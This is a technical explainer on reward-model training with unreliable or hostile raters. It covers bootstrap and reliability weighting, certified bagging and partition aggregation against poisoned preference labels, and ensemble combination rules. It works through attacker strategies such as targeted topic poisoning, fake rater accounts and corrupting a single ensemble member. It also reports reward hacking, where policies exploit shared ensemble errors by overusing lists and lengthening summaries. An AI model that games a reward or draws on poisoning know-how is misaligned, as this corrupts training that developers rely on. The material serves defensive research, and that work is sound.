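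Suppose ten raters judge the same pair of responses and eight prefer A. The best-fitting margin on the full data is 1.39. Across replicates, the share of labels for A has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so shares of 70% (a margin of 0.85) and 90% (a margin of 2.20) are both common. About 11% of replicates contain no label for B, which makes the best-fitting margin infinite.

The Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin published in 1981, avoids that problem. It keeps every comparison and multiplies each one's loss by a random weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The two labels for B always have some weight, so the margin stays finite. The share for A varies by about 12 points, almost as much as before.

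Neither version reduces the influence of bad raters. The random weights average 1 for every comparison, whoever labelled it, so if 10% of the labels are poisoned, the average replicate is also 10% poisoned. The weighted bootstrap adds a second weight that depends on the rater:

1. Estimate each rater's reliability.
2. Convert each reliability into a weight w.
3. Draw n comparisons with replacement, each with probability proportional to its rater's w. Alternatively, keep all the comparisons and multiply each one's loss by w and by a fresh random weight e.
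4. Fit a reward model.
5. Go back to step 3 and repeat until there are enough models.

In the second form of step 3, the loss for one replicate is:

Loss = −Σ w × e × log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The random weight e changes from one replicate to the next, so the fitted models differ, and their spread measures uncertainty. The reliability weight w stays the same in every replicate and reduces the influence of unreliable raters on all the models. If every w is set to 1, the models still vary, but unreliable raters keep their full influence. Setting every e to 1 leaves the developer with a single model and no measure of uncertainty. The phrase "bootstrap weights" usually refers to e, so a method that uses them may not account for rater reliability.

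If the developer scores the raters only once, every replicate uses the same scores, and the variation among the fitted models doesn't reflect the error in those scores. This error can be large. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, the score on a ten-question test has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If the developer rescores the raters within each replicate, the variation among the models also reflects this error.

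It also matters whether the developer draws comparisons or raters. Suppose ten raters have each labelled 100 comparisons and one of them is biased. If the developer draws individual comparisons, the biased rater supplies between 8% and 12% of nearly every replicate. All the models then share the bias, and their agreement looks like certainty. If the developer instead draws ten raters, each with all their labels, the biased rater is missing from 35% of replicates and appears at least twice in 26%. The models then disagree wherever that rater's view makes a difference.

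### How warmPref-PS models a rater's competence

Agnihotri and colleagues built an algorithm called Bootstrapped warmPref-PS around the two numbers they use to describe raters, deliberateness β and knowledgeability λ. It is for a learner that starts with a fixed set of comparisons and then collects numerical rewards. In each round, the learner picks one of several actions, which stand for responses a language model could give, and observes a noisy reward. The goal is to keep cumulative regret low, where regret is the reward lost by not picking the best action. One intended use is adapting a model to a single user's scores after training it on comparisons from the general population.

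The PS stands for posterior sampling. The learner draws a plausible set of reward weights θ given the data so far, picks the best action under that draw, and updates on the reward. Early draws vary widely, so the learner tries different actions. Exact draws are too hard to compute here, so the algorithm uses the bootstrap. It perturbs a loss at random, minimises it, and treats the minimising θ as an approximate draw.

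The loss has three terms. As before, θ holds the true reward weights, ϑ is the rater's private version of them, and r_θ and r_ϑ are the corresponding rewards:

L₁ = ½ × Σ (observed reward − r_θ(chosen action))²

L₂ = −Σ log σ(β × (r_ϑ(winner) − r_ϑ(loser)))

L₃ = ½ × λ² × ‖θ − ϑ‖² + ½ × (θ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (θ − μ₀)

L₁ fits θ to the rewards, and L₂ fits ϑ to the comparisons. The first part of L₃ penalises any gap between θ and ϑ. The second part keeps θ near a starting guess μ₀, and Σ₀ sets how uncertain that guess is. L₂ here is the standard negative log-likelihood, which matches the derivation in the paper's appendix. The perturbed version in the main text appears to have one sign reversed.

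In each round, the algorithm adds random noise to every past reward, shifts the terms of L₃ by random draws, and keeps each comparison with probability 0.5. The resulting Bernoulli(0.5) weights have the same relative spread as exponential weights with mean 1, but they average 0.5, so the comparisons count half as much relative to the rewards and the starting guess. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced β and λ, used exponential weights with mean 1 in an earlier algorithm that learned from demonstrations, where an expert picks an action and the learner sees the reward.

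The coin has the same odds for every comparison, so the random weights in warmPref-PS only express uncertainty. Competence enters through β and λ.

At β = 0, L₂ is constant and the labels have no effect. At a low positive β, the model predicts weak majorities even when the true margin is large. If a rater's labels favour A 74% of the time, a fit with β = 1 gives a margin of 1.05, and a fit with β = 0.48 gives 2.2. Multiplying that rater's losses by a reliability weight of 0.5 at β = 1 would leave the best-fitting margin at 1.05. Reliability weights change how much a label counts, but β also changes the size of the preference inferred from it. A correct β can therefore undo shrinkage caused by a rater's inconsistency, but only if something else fixes the scale of the rewards, as the numerical rewards do here.

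λ limits one rater's total influence. Suppose there is one feature and the labels determine ϑ with variance v. As evidence about θ, those labels have variance v + 1/λ². More labels reduce v but leave 1/λ² unchanged. At λ = 1, even a million labels from one rater count for no more than a single reward observation with a noise variance of 1. At λ = 100, the ceiling is 10,000 observations.

The algorithm extends to several raters by giving each one its own ϑ, β, λ, L₂ term and link to the shared θ. The ceiling then also limits the influence of raters who supply unusually many labels. For example, suppose two raters with β = 1 and λ = 1 judge close comparisons that differ by one unit in the feature. If one supplies 100 labels and the other 10,000, the second has about 51% of their joint influence. Equal weight per label would give that rater 99%. Agnihotri and colleagues describe this extension,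 but their experiments use one rater at a time.

### Tests of warmPref-PS

All the data were synthetic. The standard setup had 10 actions, four features, 20 comparisons and 100 rounds, with β = 10 and λ = 100. Results are averages over five runs. The baselines included posterior sampling that ignored the comparisons and a version of DPO that learned from them and then explored at random. Regret fell as β, λ or the number of comparisons rose. With β = 5, which Agnihotri and colleagues call a "mediocre" expert, five comparisons reduced regret by 25 to 50%.

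That description makes the method look better than it should. A rater with β = 5 picks the better action 73% of the time at a margin of 0.2, but 99% of the time at a margin of 1. At λ = 100, the rater's view of each feature is also typically within about 0.01 of the truth. The result also comes from only five runs, although the advantage held up in other settings. With two features and weakly correlated actions, regret was 33 for warmPref-PS and 58 without the comparisons. With five features and strongly correlated actions, the figures were 35 and 64.

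The researchers also gave the algorithm wrong values of β and λ. Regret rose with the size of the error but stayed below that of the baselines. It was also lower than the baselines' when the rater always picked the action they scored higher, instead of choosing by the Bradley-Terry rule. In the test of λ, the true value was 1,000, so the rater's view was almost exact, and the main possible error was trusting a good rater too little. This test therefore provides little evidence about trusting a bad rater too much, which could do more damage.

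Nobody knows β in advance. Agnihotri and colleagues estimated it by choosing the value that made the labels most probable. They also tried dividing a constant by the entropy of the actions in the dataset, which measures how evenly spread the actions are. Both estimates gave higher regret than the true β but lower regret than ignoring the comparisons. The entropy method makes more sense for the demonstrations that Hao and colleagues studied, because the expert picks the actions and scattered choices suggest a low β. In a comparison dataset, someone else usually picks the pairs, so only the rater's choices within those pairs are evidence about the rater.

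Hao and colleagues provide evidence for two other parts of the approach. They compared an algorithm that modelled the expert's competence with one that used the same rewards but assumed the expert acted at random. Modelling competence reduced regret substantially, while assuming random actions barely improved on having no demonstrations. In a problem with two features, where they could compute the posterior almost exactly, the bootstrap version had very similar regret to the version using that posterior.

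The theory for warmPref-PS also gives a number of comparisons that is enough to identify the better of two actions. With no initial preference between them, a perfectly knowledgeable rater and a 5% chance of error, the formula becomes:

N = log(19) / (β × margin) = 2.9 / (β × margin)

This gives about 3 comparisons when β × margin is 1, and 29 when it is 0.1. By Bayes' rule, however, N seems to be how many more labels one action needs than the other, which equals the number of comparisons only if every label agrees. At β × margin = 0.1, the rater picks the better action 52.5% of the time, so a lead of 29 labels takes about 590 comparisons on average. Halving a low β therefore roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, whereas under the formula it would only double.

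None of these tests included poisoned labels, and the rater model doesn't account for them, because it requires β to be at least zero and centres each rater's ϑ on the true θ. If a hostile rater reversed every preference and the developer assumed λ = 100, the algorithm would fit ϑ to the reversed preferences and pull its estimate of θ toward ϑ. The numerical rewards would eventually correct this, because they measure θ directly.

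### PSPL, which learns only from comparisons

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, apply the same rater model to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, PSPL, has to learn how the environment responds to actions as well as which outcomes the rater prefers. Instead of numerical rewards, it receives the rater's comparisons between pairs of complete runs. It aims to find the best policy by the end, regardless of mistakes along the way.

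In each episode, PSPL perturbs its loss twice with random weights to get two plausible models of the rewards and the environment. It computes the best policy under each model and runs each policy once, and the rater says which run was better. The weights keep each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each original one with probability 0.6, values the team chose because they performed best. With these values, the fitted models vary less than they would under a standard bootstrap, so their spread may understate the real uncertainty.

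PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods on RiverSwim and MountainCar, two small simulated control problems. Only one of those methods used the original comparisons. As with warmPref-PS, more comparisons and higher values of β and λ reduced regret. Misstating these values raised regret, but PSPL kept its advantage.

A third test started with 50,000 comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human preferences between generated images. An idealised rater with perfect knowledge and consistency then replaced the humans. It chose by a fixed formula that combined two automatic quality scores, and the same formula graded the final images. PSPL's images scored higher than those of the only other method tested, but the experiment shows little about how PSPL handles unreliable people. Neither the PSPL experiments nor the warmPref-PS experiments included poisoned labels.

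Poisoned labels could be more dangerous in PSPL, which has no numerical rewards to check the rater's preferences against. If one rater reversed every preference, both the original and the new comparisons would favor the worst policy, and the algorithm would have no evidence to contradict them.

Agnihotri and colleagues also acknowledge that λ is "not quite 'estimable'". One rater in one environment provides a single ϑ, which gives almost no information about how widely ϑ varies. With many raters, the differences between their fitted values of ϑ would show how much their knowledge typically varies. But an error that all the raters share would move every ϑ in the same direction and leave those differences unchanged.

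### Turning a reliability score into a weight

A developer who uses reliability weights instead of a full rater model has to choose how to convert a score into a weight. For votes on a single comparison with independent errors, the best weight is the logarithm of the factor by which each vote multiplies the odds in Dawid-Skene:

w = log(p / (1 − p))

Another rule weights each label by the rater's edge, 2p − 1. This suits training data in which most comparisons have one label and the model combines evidence across many of them. On close comparisons, the signal in a rater's labels is proportional to their edge and the noise is about the same for every rater, so weighting by the edge gives the most precise combined estimate. A third option is to use p itself as the weight.

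| Reliability | Weight = reliability | Weight = edge | Weight = log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.41 |

Using p itself as the weight gives someone who guesses at random more than half the weight of a rater who is right 90% of the time. The other two rules give the guesser no weight. They differ most when p is near 1, because the log-odds weight more than doubles between 0.9 and 0.99 and becomes infinite at 1. Under the log-odds rule, a rater who gets 10 out of 10 test questions right would outvote everyone else, so the rule needs shrunken estimates or a cap.

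When a rater's reliability score is below 0.5, both the edge and the log-odds are negative. In a vote, a negative weight reverses the label, as a negative trust value does in TriTrust-PBRL. Resampling cannot use negative weights, because a comparison cannot be drawn a negative number of times. The developer can instead set the weight to zero, which discards the information in the rater's labels, or reverse the labels first and use a positive weight. Reversal requires confidence that the rater's true reliability is below 0.5, because reversing an honest rater's labels corrupts good data.

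### Selecting raters or sampling from all of them

Hard selection keeps the comparisons with the highest weights and drops the rest. Soft sampling can draw any comparison with a positive weight, but draws low-weight ones less often. In *ANML*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) define both methods for general classification data. Their selection rule keeps the top 70% of examples by weight, and their sampling rule draws example i with probability wᵢ / Σw. They used selection in their experiments because it gives a stronger defence when the weights are right.

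Suppose 10% of comparisons have hostile labels and the developer keeps the top 70% by estimated reliability. If the hostile labels all rank at the bottom, selection removes all of them, along with 22% of the honest labels. If the ranking is random, 10% of the remaining labels are still hostile and the developer has lost 30% of the data. If the hostile labels all rank at the top, their share rises to 14%.

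Soft sampling never removes a group completely, so it also keeps some evidence from honest raters with unusual views, while selection can leave the reward model with no labels from them. The edge rule with negative weights set to zero combines the two approaches by dropping raters whose reliability is at or below 0.5 and sampling the others according to their edge.

Either approach can do worse than ignoring the trust scores if those scores are bad. The *ANML* weight multiplies four factors: how well an example's gradient agrees with its neighbours', whether anyone has verified the data, the contributor's reputation, and the data's age. Zahn and colleagues report that when the trust scores were random noise, the product performed up to 85% worse than the gradient factor alone. Because the factors are multiplied, one that is wrongly near zero can remove a good example whatever the others are.

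Their remedy is a gate with two checks. If the product of verification and reputation is above 0.35 for every example, the gate turns selection off and weights everything equally. Otherwise, it uses the trust scores only if they correlate well enough with the gradient factor. With no attack, this gave 2.3% error, the same as equal weights. With 5 to 40% of labels under attack, error ranged from 2.9% to 14.4%. Zahn and colleagues prove only that the gate falls back to one baseline or another under stated conditions, which is weaker than their claim that it guarantees their method never does worse than the best baseline. If hostile contributors all had good credentials, the first check would give them full weight.

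### How much influence bad labels keep

The contamination share measures what is left after weighting. Suppose a fraction h of the labels are hostile, with an average weight of w_h, and the other labels are correct, with an average weight of w_o. Then:

contamination share = h × w_h / (h × w_h + (1 − h) × w_o)

If 10% of labels are hostile and have a weight of 0.2 against 1 for the others, they make up 0.02 / 0.92, or 2.2%, of the resampled data. If the hostile raters have earned a weight of 1 while honest ones average 0.7, the hostile share is 0.10 / 0.73, or 13.7%, which is worse than the 10% that equal weights would give.

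Weighting multiplies the odds of contamination by w_h / w_o. The table applies the two weight ratios to other starting shares:

| Hostile labels before weighting | Hostile weight 0.2, others 1 | Hostile weight 1, others 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 13.7% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 38.0% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 58.8% |

The starting share is a share of labels, so it can be much higher than the share of raters who are hostile. If 2% of raters are hostile and each supplies five times as many labels as an honest rater, they supply 9.3% of the labels.

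Hostile labels can also have a low share of the total weight overall but a high share on one topic. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons are hostile and all of them concern one topic, which has only 300 honest comparisons. If each hostile label has a weight of 0.2 and each honest label a weight of 1, hostile labels make up 2.2% of the total weight overall. On that topic, they make up 40%, with a weight of 200 against 300 for the honest labels. A developer who expects targeted attacks should therefore calculate the share for each topic.

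Resampling also changes which bad labels each model is trained on. If the 10% of labels that are hostile have weight 0.2 and the rest have weight 1, each hostile label is missing from about 80% of replicates, compared with 34% for each honest label. Every replicate still contains about 2.2% hostile labels. Whether an ensemble of models trained on different replicates further reduces the influence of hostile labels depends on how it combines the models' outputs.

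### The cost in effective sample size

Uneven weights make the data behave like a smaller dataset. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the actual number of raters or labels. Suppose 20 raters have weight 1, 80 have weight 0.1, and all supply the same number of labels. The weights sum to 28 and their squares sum to 20.8, so the effective sample size is 28²/20.8, or about 38 raters instead of 100. If all the raters were equally good, the standard error of an average over them would be 63% larger with these weights than with equal weights.

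The loss may be worth accepting if the low-weight raters really are worse. To include quality in the calculation, multiply each weight in the numerator by the rater's edge a:

(Σ w × a)² / Σw²

For close comparisons with independent errors, this gives the number of perfectly reliable raters who would produce an equally precise estimate. The table applies both formulas to 20 raters with reliability 0.9 and 80 with reliability 0.6. The more reliable raters always have weight 1.

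| Rule | Weight of the 80 weaker raters | Effective sample size | Equivalent number of perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 100 | 10.2 |
| Weight = reliability | 0.67 | 97 | 12.8 |
| Weight = edge | 0.25 | 64 | 16.0 |
| Weight = log-odds | 0.18 | 53 | 15.8 |
| Fixed low weight | 0.1 | 38 | 14.9 |
| Drop the weaker raters | 0 | 20 | 12.8 |

Weighting by the edge gives 57% more value than equal weighting here, although it reduces the effective sample size to 64. Dropping the weaker raters loses a fifth of that value, because 80 people who are right 60% of the time still provide some information together. The edge and log-odds rules perform almost equally well, so the exact formula matters less than getting the scores roughly right.

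Weighting raters by wrong scores can lose much of the information in their labels. Suppose all 100 raters have a reliability of 0.8, but a faulty test has given 80 of them a weight of 0.1. Together they would be as informative as 36 perfect raters under equal weights, but fewer than 14 under the faulty ones.

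## How much an ensemble limits bad labels

An ensemble can limit the effect of bad labels only if some of its members are trained without them and the rule for combining outputs lets those members determine the result. Training members on ordinary bootstrap replicates fails the first condition, because almost every replicate contains about the same proportion of bad labels as the original data.

### Why averaging replicates gives little protection

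Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons have poisoned labels, and each model in an ensemble is trained on a bootstrap replicate of 10,000 comparisons drawn with replacement. The replicates are 10% poisoned on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. About 95% of them are between 9.4% and 10.6% poisoned, so a developer who averages 100 models is combining models trained on nearly the same share of poisoned labels. Reliability weights can lower that share in every replicate, but averaging the models doesn't lower it further.

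Smaller replicates have the same expected share, but they spread the poison less evenly. If 10 of 10,000 labels are poisoned, a replicate of m draws misses all of them with this probability:

P(clean) = (1 − 10/10,000)^m

When 0.1% of the labels are poisoned, the probability that a replicate contains no poisoned label is about 0.61 for 500 draws and 0.00005 for 10,000. Among replicates of 500 draws, about 30% contain one poisoned label and 9% contain more. A replicate with one poisoned label is 0.2% poisoned, twice the original share, but the average over all replicates is still 0.1%. Averaging the models' margins therefore keeps most of the poison's influence. A majority vote can remove it, because most of the models were trained on no poisoned labels.

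This only works for very small attacks. With 500 draws per replicate, most replicates are clean only if at most 13 of the 10,000 labels are poisoned. If 1% of the labels are poisoned, fewer than 1% of these replicates are clean. If 10% are poisoned, the developer would have to train each model on at most six comparisons to keep most replicates clean.

### Certified bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains one model on each replicate and lets the models vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned the argument about clean replicates into a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training examples. They worked with image classifiers. For a reward model, the prediction would be which of two given responses is better, and the procedure would run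 as follows:

1. Draw many small subsets at random and train a model on each.
2. Let the models vote and measure the gap. If 95% choose A and 5% choose B, the gap is 0.90.
3. Assume that the attacker fully controls every model whose subset contains an altered example. Each vote that switches from A to B narrows the gap by two votes, so A still wins if the altered examples reach less than half the gap, here 45% of the models.
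4. Find the largest number of altered examples, r, that keeps the chance of reaching a subset, 1 − (1 − r/n)^m, below half the gap.

With n = 10,000 comparisons, this gives:

| Draws per subset | Subsets that miss 10 altered examples | Certified changes at a gap of 0.9 | Certified changes at a gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 59 | 28 |
| 500 | 61% | 11 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0 | 0 |

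Full-size replicates give no guarantee, because even one altered example appears in 63% of them. In the worst case, which the proof has to allow for, the attacker could overturn a unanimous vote. The table also makes small subsets look better than they are, because it holds the gap fixed. Models trained on less data make more mistakes and disagree more, which narrows the gap.

Computing the exact vote shares would require training a model on every possible subset. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and used conservative estimates of the shares, so their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, they used subsets of 100 examples. The ensemble classified 91.1% of test images correctly with a certificate against 100 altered examples. By the formula, 100 altered examples appear in only 15% of these subsets, so any vote gap above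 about 0.31 is enough to certify a prediction. But 100 examples are only 0.17% of the training set. They also proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the models learn.

Certificates on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, improved considerably when the models used features from a pretrained image classifier. Reward models could benefit in the same way, since they start from pretrained language models. In both cases, the certificate is valid only if the attacker did not tamper with the pretraining.

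### Partition aggregation

With random draws, one bad example can enter several subsets. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) prevents this by assigning each example to exactly one subset. It chooses the subset with a hash function, which turns the example's content into a number. Because the choice depends only on that content, adding or removing one example cannot move any other. One model trains on each subset, and the models vote.

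Adding or removing an example changes at most one model, so the certificate is half the gap in votes, rounded down. If 21 models vote 18 to 3 for A, the gap is 15 and the certificate is 7. Seven switched votes would leave A ahead by 11 to 10, and an eighth would reverse the result. Unlike the certificate from bagging, this one doesn't rely on estimated probabilities. It cannot exceed half the number of subsets.

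Changing an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may hash to a different subset. For flipped preference labels, a developer can avoid this by hashing only the prompt and the two responses. The responses need a fixed order, such as alphabetical, because many datasets list the preferred response first, and a flipped label would swap them.

Levine and Feizi use a similar trick in a version of their method that defends only against flipped labels. In that version, every model also uses features learned from all the images without their labels. The table compares the two versions on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the number of changes the ensemble can withstand on at least half of the test images while still classifying them correctly.

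| Version | Subsets | Images per subset | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Any change | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Any change | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Flipped labels only | 50 | 1,000 | 89% | 91% | 25 |
| Flipped labels only | 250 | 200 | 86% | 90% | 124 |
| Flipped labels only | 1,000 | 50 | 76% | 89% | 392 |

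In the general version, each model learns everything from its own subset, so accuracy falls sharply as the subsets shrink. With 1,000 subsets, the vote is wrong on more than half of the images, so there is no median certificate. In the version for flipped labels, the models share features, which keeps them accurate enough with small subsets, and the median certificate reaches 0.8% of the training labels.

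Reward models resemble the second version if the prompts and responses are trustworthy and only the labels are suspect. But their votes would probably be closer, because human preferences are harder to predict than the contents of a photograph. If 66 of 101 reward models choose A and 35 choose B, the certificate covers only 15 changed labels.

Other ways of dividing the data may not do much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if its members use the most data-efficient learning method. The result depends on an unproved conjecture. If the conjecture holds, large improvements would have to come from models that learn more from each label.

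### Splitting by rater

These certificates count examples, but one rater can supply hundreds of them. Suppose a rater has given 500 of the 10,000 labels, and the developer splits the data at random into 20 subsets, each used to train one model. Each subset gets about 25 of that rater's labels, and the chance that a particular subset gets none is less than one in a billion, so the rater's labels almost certainly help train all 20 models. A certificate from 20 subsets covers at most 10 altered examples, so it can't guarantee the result if the rater's 500 labels are bad.

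In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) show that certified protection disappears once altered examples can reach more than half of the models. They therefore use hashing to limit how many models one example can reach. A developer can limit each rater's reach in the same way by hashing the rater's identifier instead of the comparison. All 500 of the rater's labels then go into one subset, so the rater controls at most one of the 20 votes. Levine and Feizi's proof still holds because it allows any fixed function of the example to assign examples to subsets, and the rater's identifier is part of the example.

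The certificate is now measured in raters. If 21 models vote 18 to 3, no group of seven raters could have changed the result by labelling differently, even if together they supplied a third of the data.

Using more subsets can protect against more hostile raters, but each model then learns from fewer people. MultiPref has 227 raters, so 21 subsets would have about 11 raters each, and the ensemble could be certified against at most 10 hostile raters. With 101 subsets, that limit rises to 50, but each model would learn from only two or three people, and one person's habits could dominate it.

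Splitting by rater also concentrates the damage. Suppose 10 of 200 raters are hostile and everyone supplies the same number of labels. Under a random split into 20 subsets, every model gets about 5% of its labels from hostile raters. Under a split by rater, each subset has 10 raters. On average, about 59% of the subsets have no hostile rater, but the others get at least 10% of their labels from hostile raters. If the models can tolerate 5% contamination, an ensemble trained on the random split may predict as well or better in ordinary use.

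Splitting by rater helps most clearly against attacks on one topic. In the earlier example, the topic had 1,000 hostile labels and only 300 honest ones. A random split reproduces that ratio in nearly every subset, so most of the models learn the wrong answer and the ensemble votes for it. If two raters supplied all 1,000 hostile labels, a split by rater confines those labels to at most two subsets. The models trained on the other subsets each have only a few honest labels on that topic, but no hostile ones.

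All this depends on identifiers that correspond to people. One person with 11 accounts could reach 11 of 21 subsets and control the vote.

### Mean, median, vote and worst case

A reward-model ensemble has to combine its members' numerical scores rather than just count votes. Common rules are the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the combined score when members disagree.

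The rules differ in how they handle one bad member. Suppose four of five models score response A at 1 and response B at 0, and poisoned labels have distorted the fifth. In one case, the fifth model scores A at −9 and B at 0. In the other, it scores A at 1 and B at 10.

| Rule | Fifth model underrates A | Fifth model overrates B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A −1, B 0: chooses B | A 1, B 2: chooses B |
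| Median | A 1, B 0: chooses A | A 1, B 0: chooses A |
| Majority vote | 4 to 1: chooses A | 4 to 1: chooses A |
| Minimum | A −9, B 0: chooses B | A 1, B 0: chooses A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | A −5, B 0: chooses B | A 1, B −2: chooses A |

The mean fails in both cases because one member with an extreme score can shift it a long way. The minimum works against an attacker who promotes a bad response, but it also lets any member block a good response by giving it a low score. For example, an attacker who wants the policy to avoid criticising a company needs to corrupt only one model. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean has the same weakness. The median and the vote withstand two bad members out of five.

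That protection has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. If the errors of five models are independent and normally distributed, the variance of their median is 43% larger than that of their mean. A vote also discards the size of each preference, so a slight improvement and a large one both score 5 to 0 if all five models agree. With three or more responses, majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no single set of reward scores can represent.

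The median and the minimum also need scores with a common zero, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 20 points lower than the others', its score is always the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. The mean doesn't need this correction, because a constant added to one model's scores shifts the averages for A and B equally. It is still sensitive to scale, since a model with larger margins has more influence.

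### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Developers might also be able to use disagreement between an ensemble's members to detect bad or insufficient labels. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested how well disagreement predicts error. They trained bootstrapped ensembles to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started from the same pretrained language model with a new random output layer. For each member, they gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member trained on about half the data.

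The researchers trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the correct answers. They then trained the ensembles on labels that this model generated. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping the data gave no statistically significant improvement over using different random output layers alone. Using the ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random.

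Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Their experiment had no poisoned labels, but the weighting scheme would have offered little protection against them. Each comparison is used to train half of the members, so if 10 labels are poisoned, only about one member in 1,000 is trained on none of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But when two models pretrained with different seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time.

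The team grouped these models into ensembles of five and used them to pick the best of several sampled summaries. The table covers the largest of these reward models, with ensemble scores averaged. It shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy, as judged by a still larger reward model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
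| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble and could have shared its errors, but a different language model that was not trained on those data also judged the ensembles' choices better than those of single models. The combination rules performed similarly, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The experiments only tested ensembles whose members were all trained on the same ordinary data, so they do not show whether the mean is safe when poisoned labels have corrupted one member.

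The ensembles failed where their members made the same mistake. In the helpful-assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the number of details that could be wrong.

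This is the herding in the title. All the members had learned to give these features high scores, so there was no disagreement for the ensemble to use. The lists are the most worrying case, because raters had shown no clear preference for them. Their overuse seems to come from how the models generalise beyond the training data, so cleaner labels might not have prevented it. Giving the members separate data may not be enough either. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset. The policy's scores rose under both models but drifted apart as training went on. Because the two models shared their pretraining, the gap may understate the problem.

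### From one comparison to a trained policy

A certificate for one comparison covers two fixed responses, but policy training searches for whatever the ensemble scores highest. Suppose poisoned labels make the ensemble overrate one response in 1,000 and certificates cover all the others. A test on random responses would show that 99.9% are safe. But if the policy generates 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 is overrated.

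Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because a response's probability grows exponentially with its score. If a response starts with a probability of 0.1% and scores 7 while every other response scores 0, its probability rises to 52% at a penalty strength of τ = 1. The certificates remain correct, but they now cover only about half of the policy's output.

A certificate for the winner of a vote also doesn't cover the size of the reward, which matters when training compares several responses with their average. Suppose four responses have scores of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Their average is 0, so training encourages the first two. If an error raises the last score from −1 to 9, the average becomes 2.5, and training encourages only the worst response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a partial remedy,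 SignCert-PO. For each response, the method calculates the smallest change in the reward model's parameters that would move the response's score to the other side of the average. It gives less weight in training to responses that need only a small change.

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most of the paper's tests, and it helped most when preference data were scarce. However, its guarantee covers changes to the reward model's parameters only up to a certain size. It doesn't establish how many poisoned labels would cause a change that large, so it cannot replace a certificate against poisoning.

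A more direct approach is to combine votes from policies instead of reward models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) splits Anthropic-HH into 20 subsets and trains a policy on each with DPO. The 20 policies then vote on every next token (a word or piece of a word), a method called partition aggregation. For two small models, the table shows how often this method certified the first token and the average length of the opening it certified.

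| Altered comparisons | OLMo-1B: first token | OLMo-1B: opening | Gemma2-2B: first token | Gemma2-2B: opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6.1 tokens | 86% | 5.8 tokens |
| 5 | 70% | 1.4 tokens | 45% | 1.3 tokens |
| 9 | 46% | 0.5 tokens | 10% | 0.3 tokens |

The openings are short because each vote depends on the text so far. A certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four are unchanged, so the certificate for a whole passage is only as large as the smallest certificate for any of its tokens. With nine altered comparisons, adding a run-off vote raised the figure for OLMo-1B's first token from 46% to 62%, but nine comparisons are less than 0.01% of a dataset with more than 100,000.

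Many changes of wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many alterations an attacker needs to produce a particular harmful text. This takes more switched votes than just changing the wording. If 21 models split 13 to 8 between two tokens, three switched votes can change the winner, but a token with no votes needs at least seven to win. For unsafe responses taken from the dataset, OLMo-1B's average certified length was about 21 tokens against one altered comparison and 9 tokens against nine altered comparisons.

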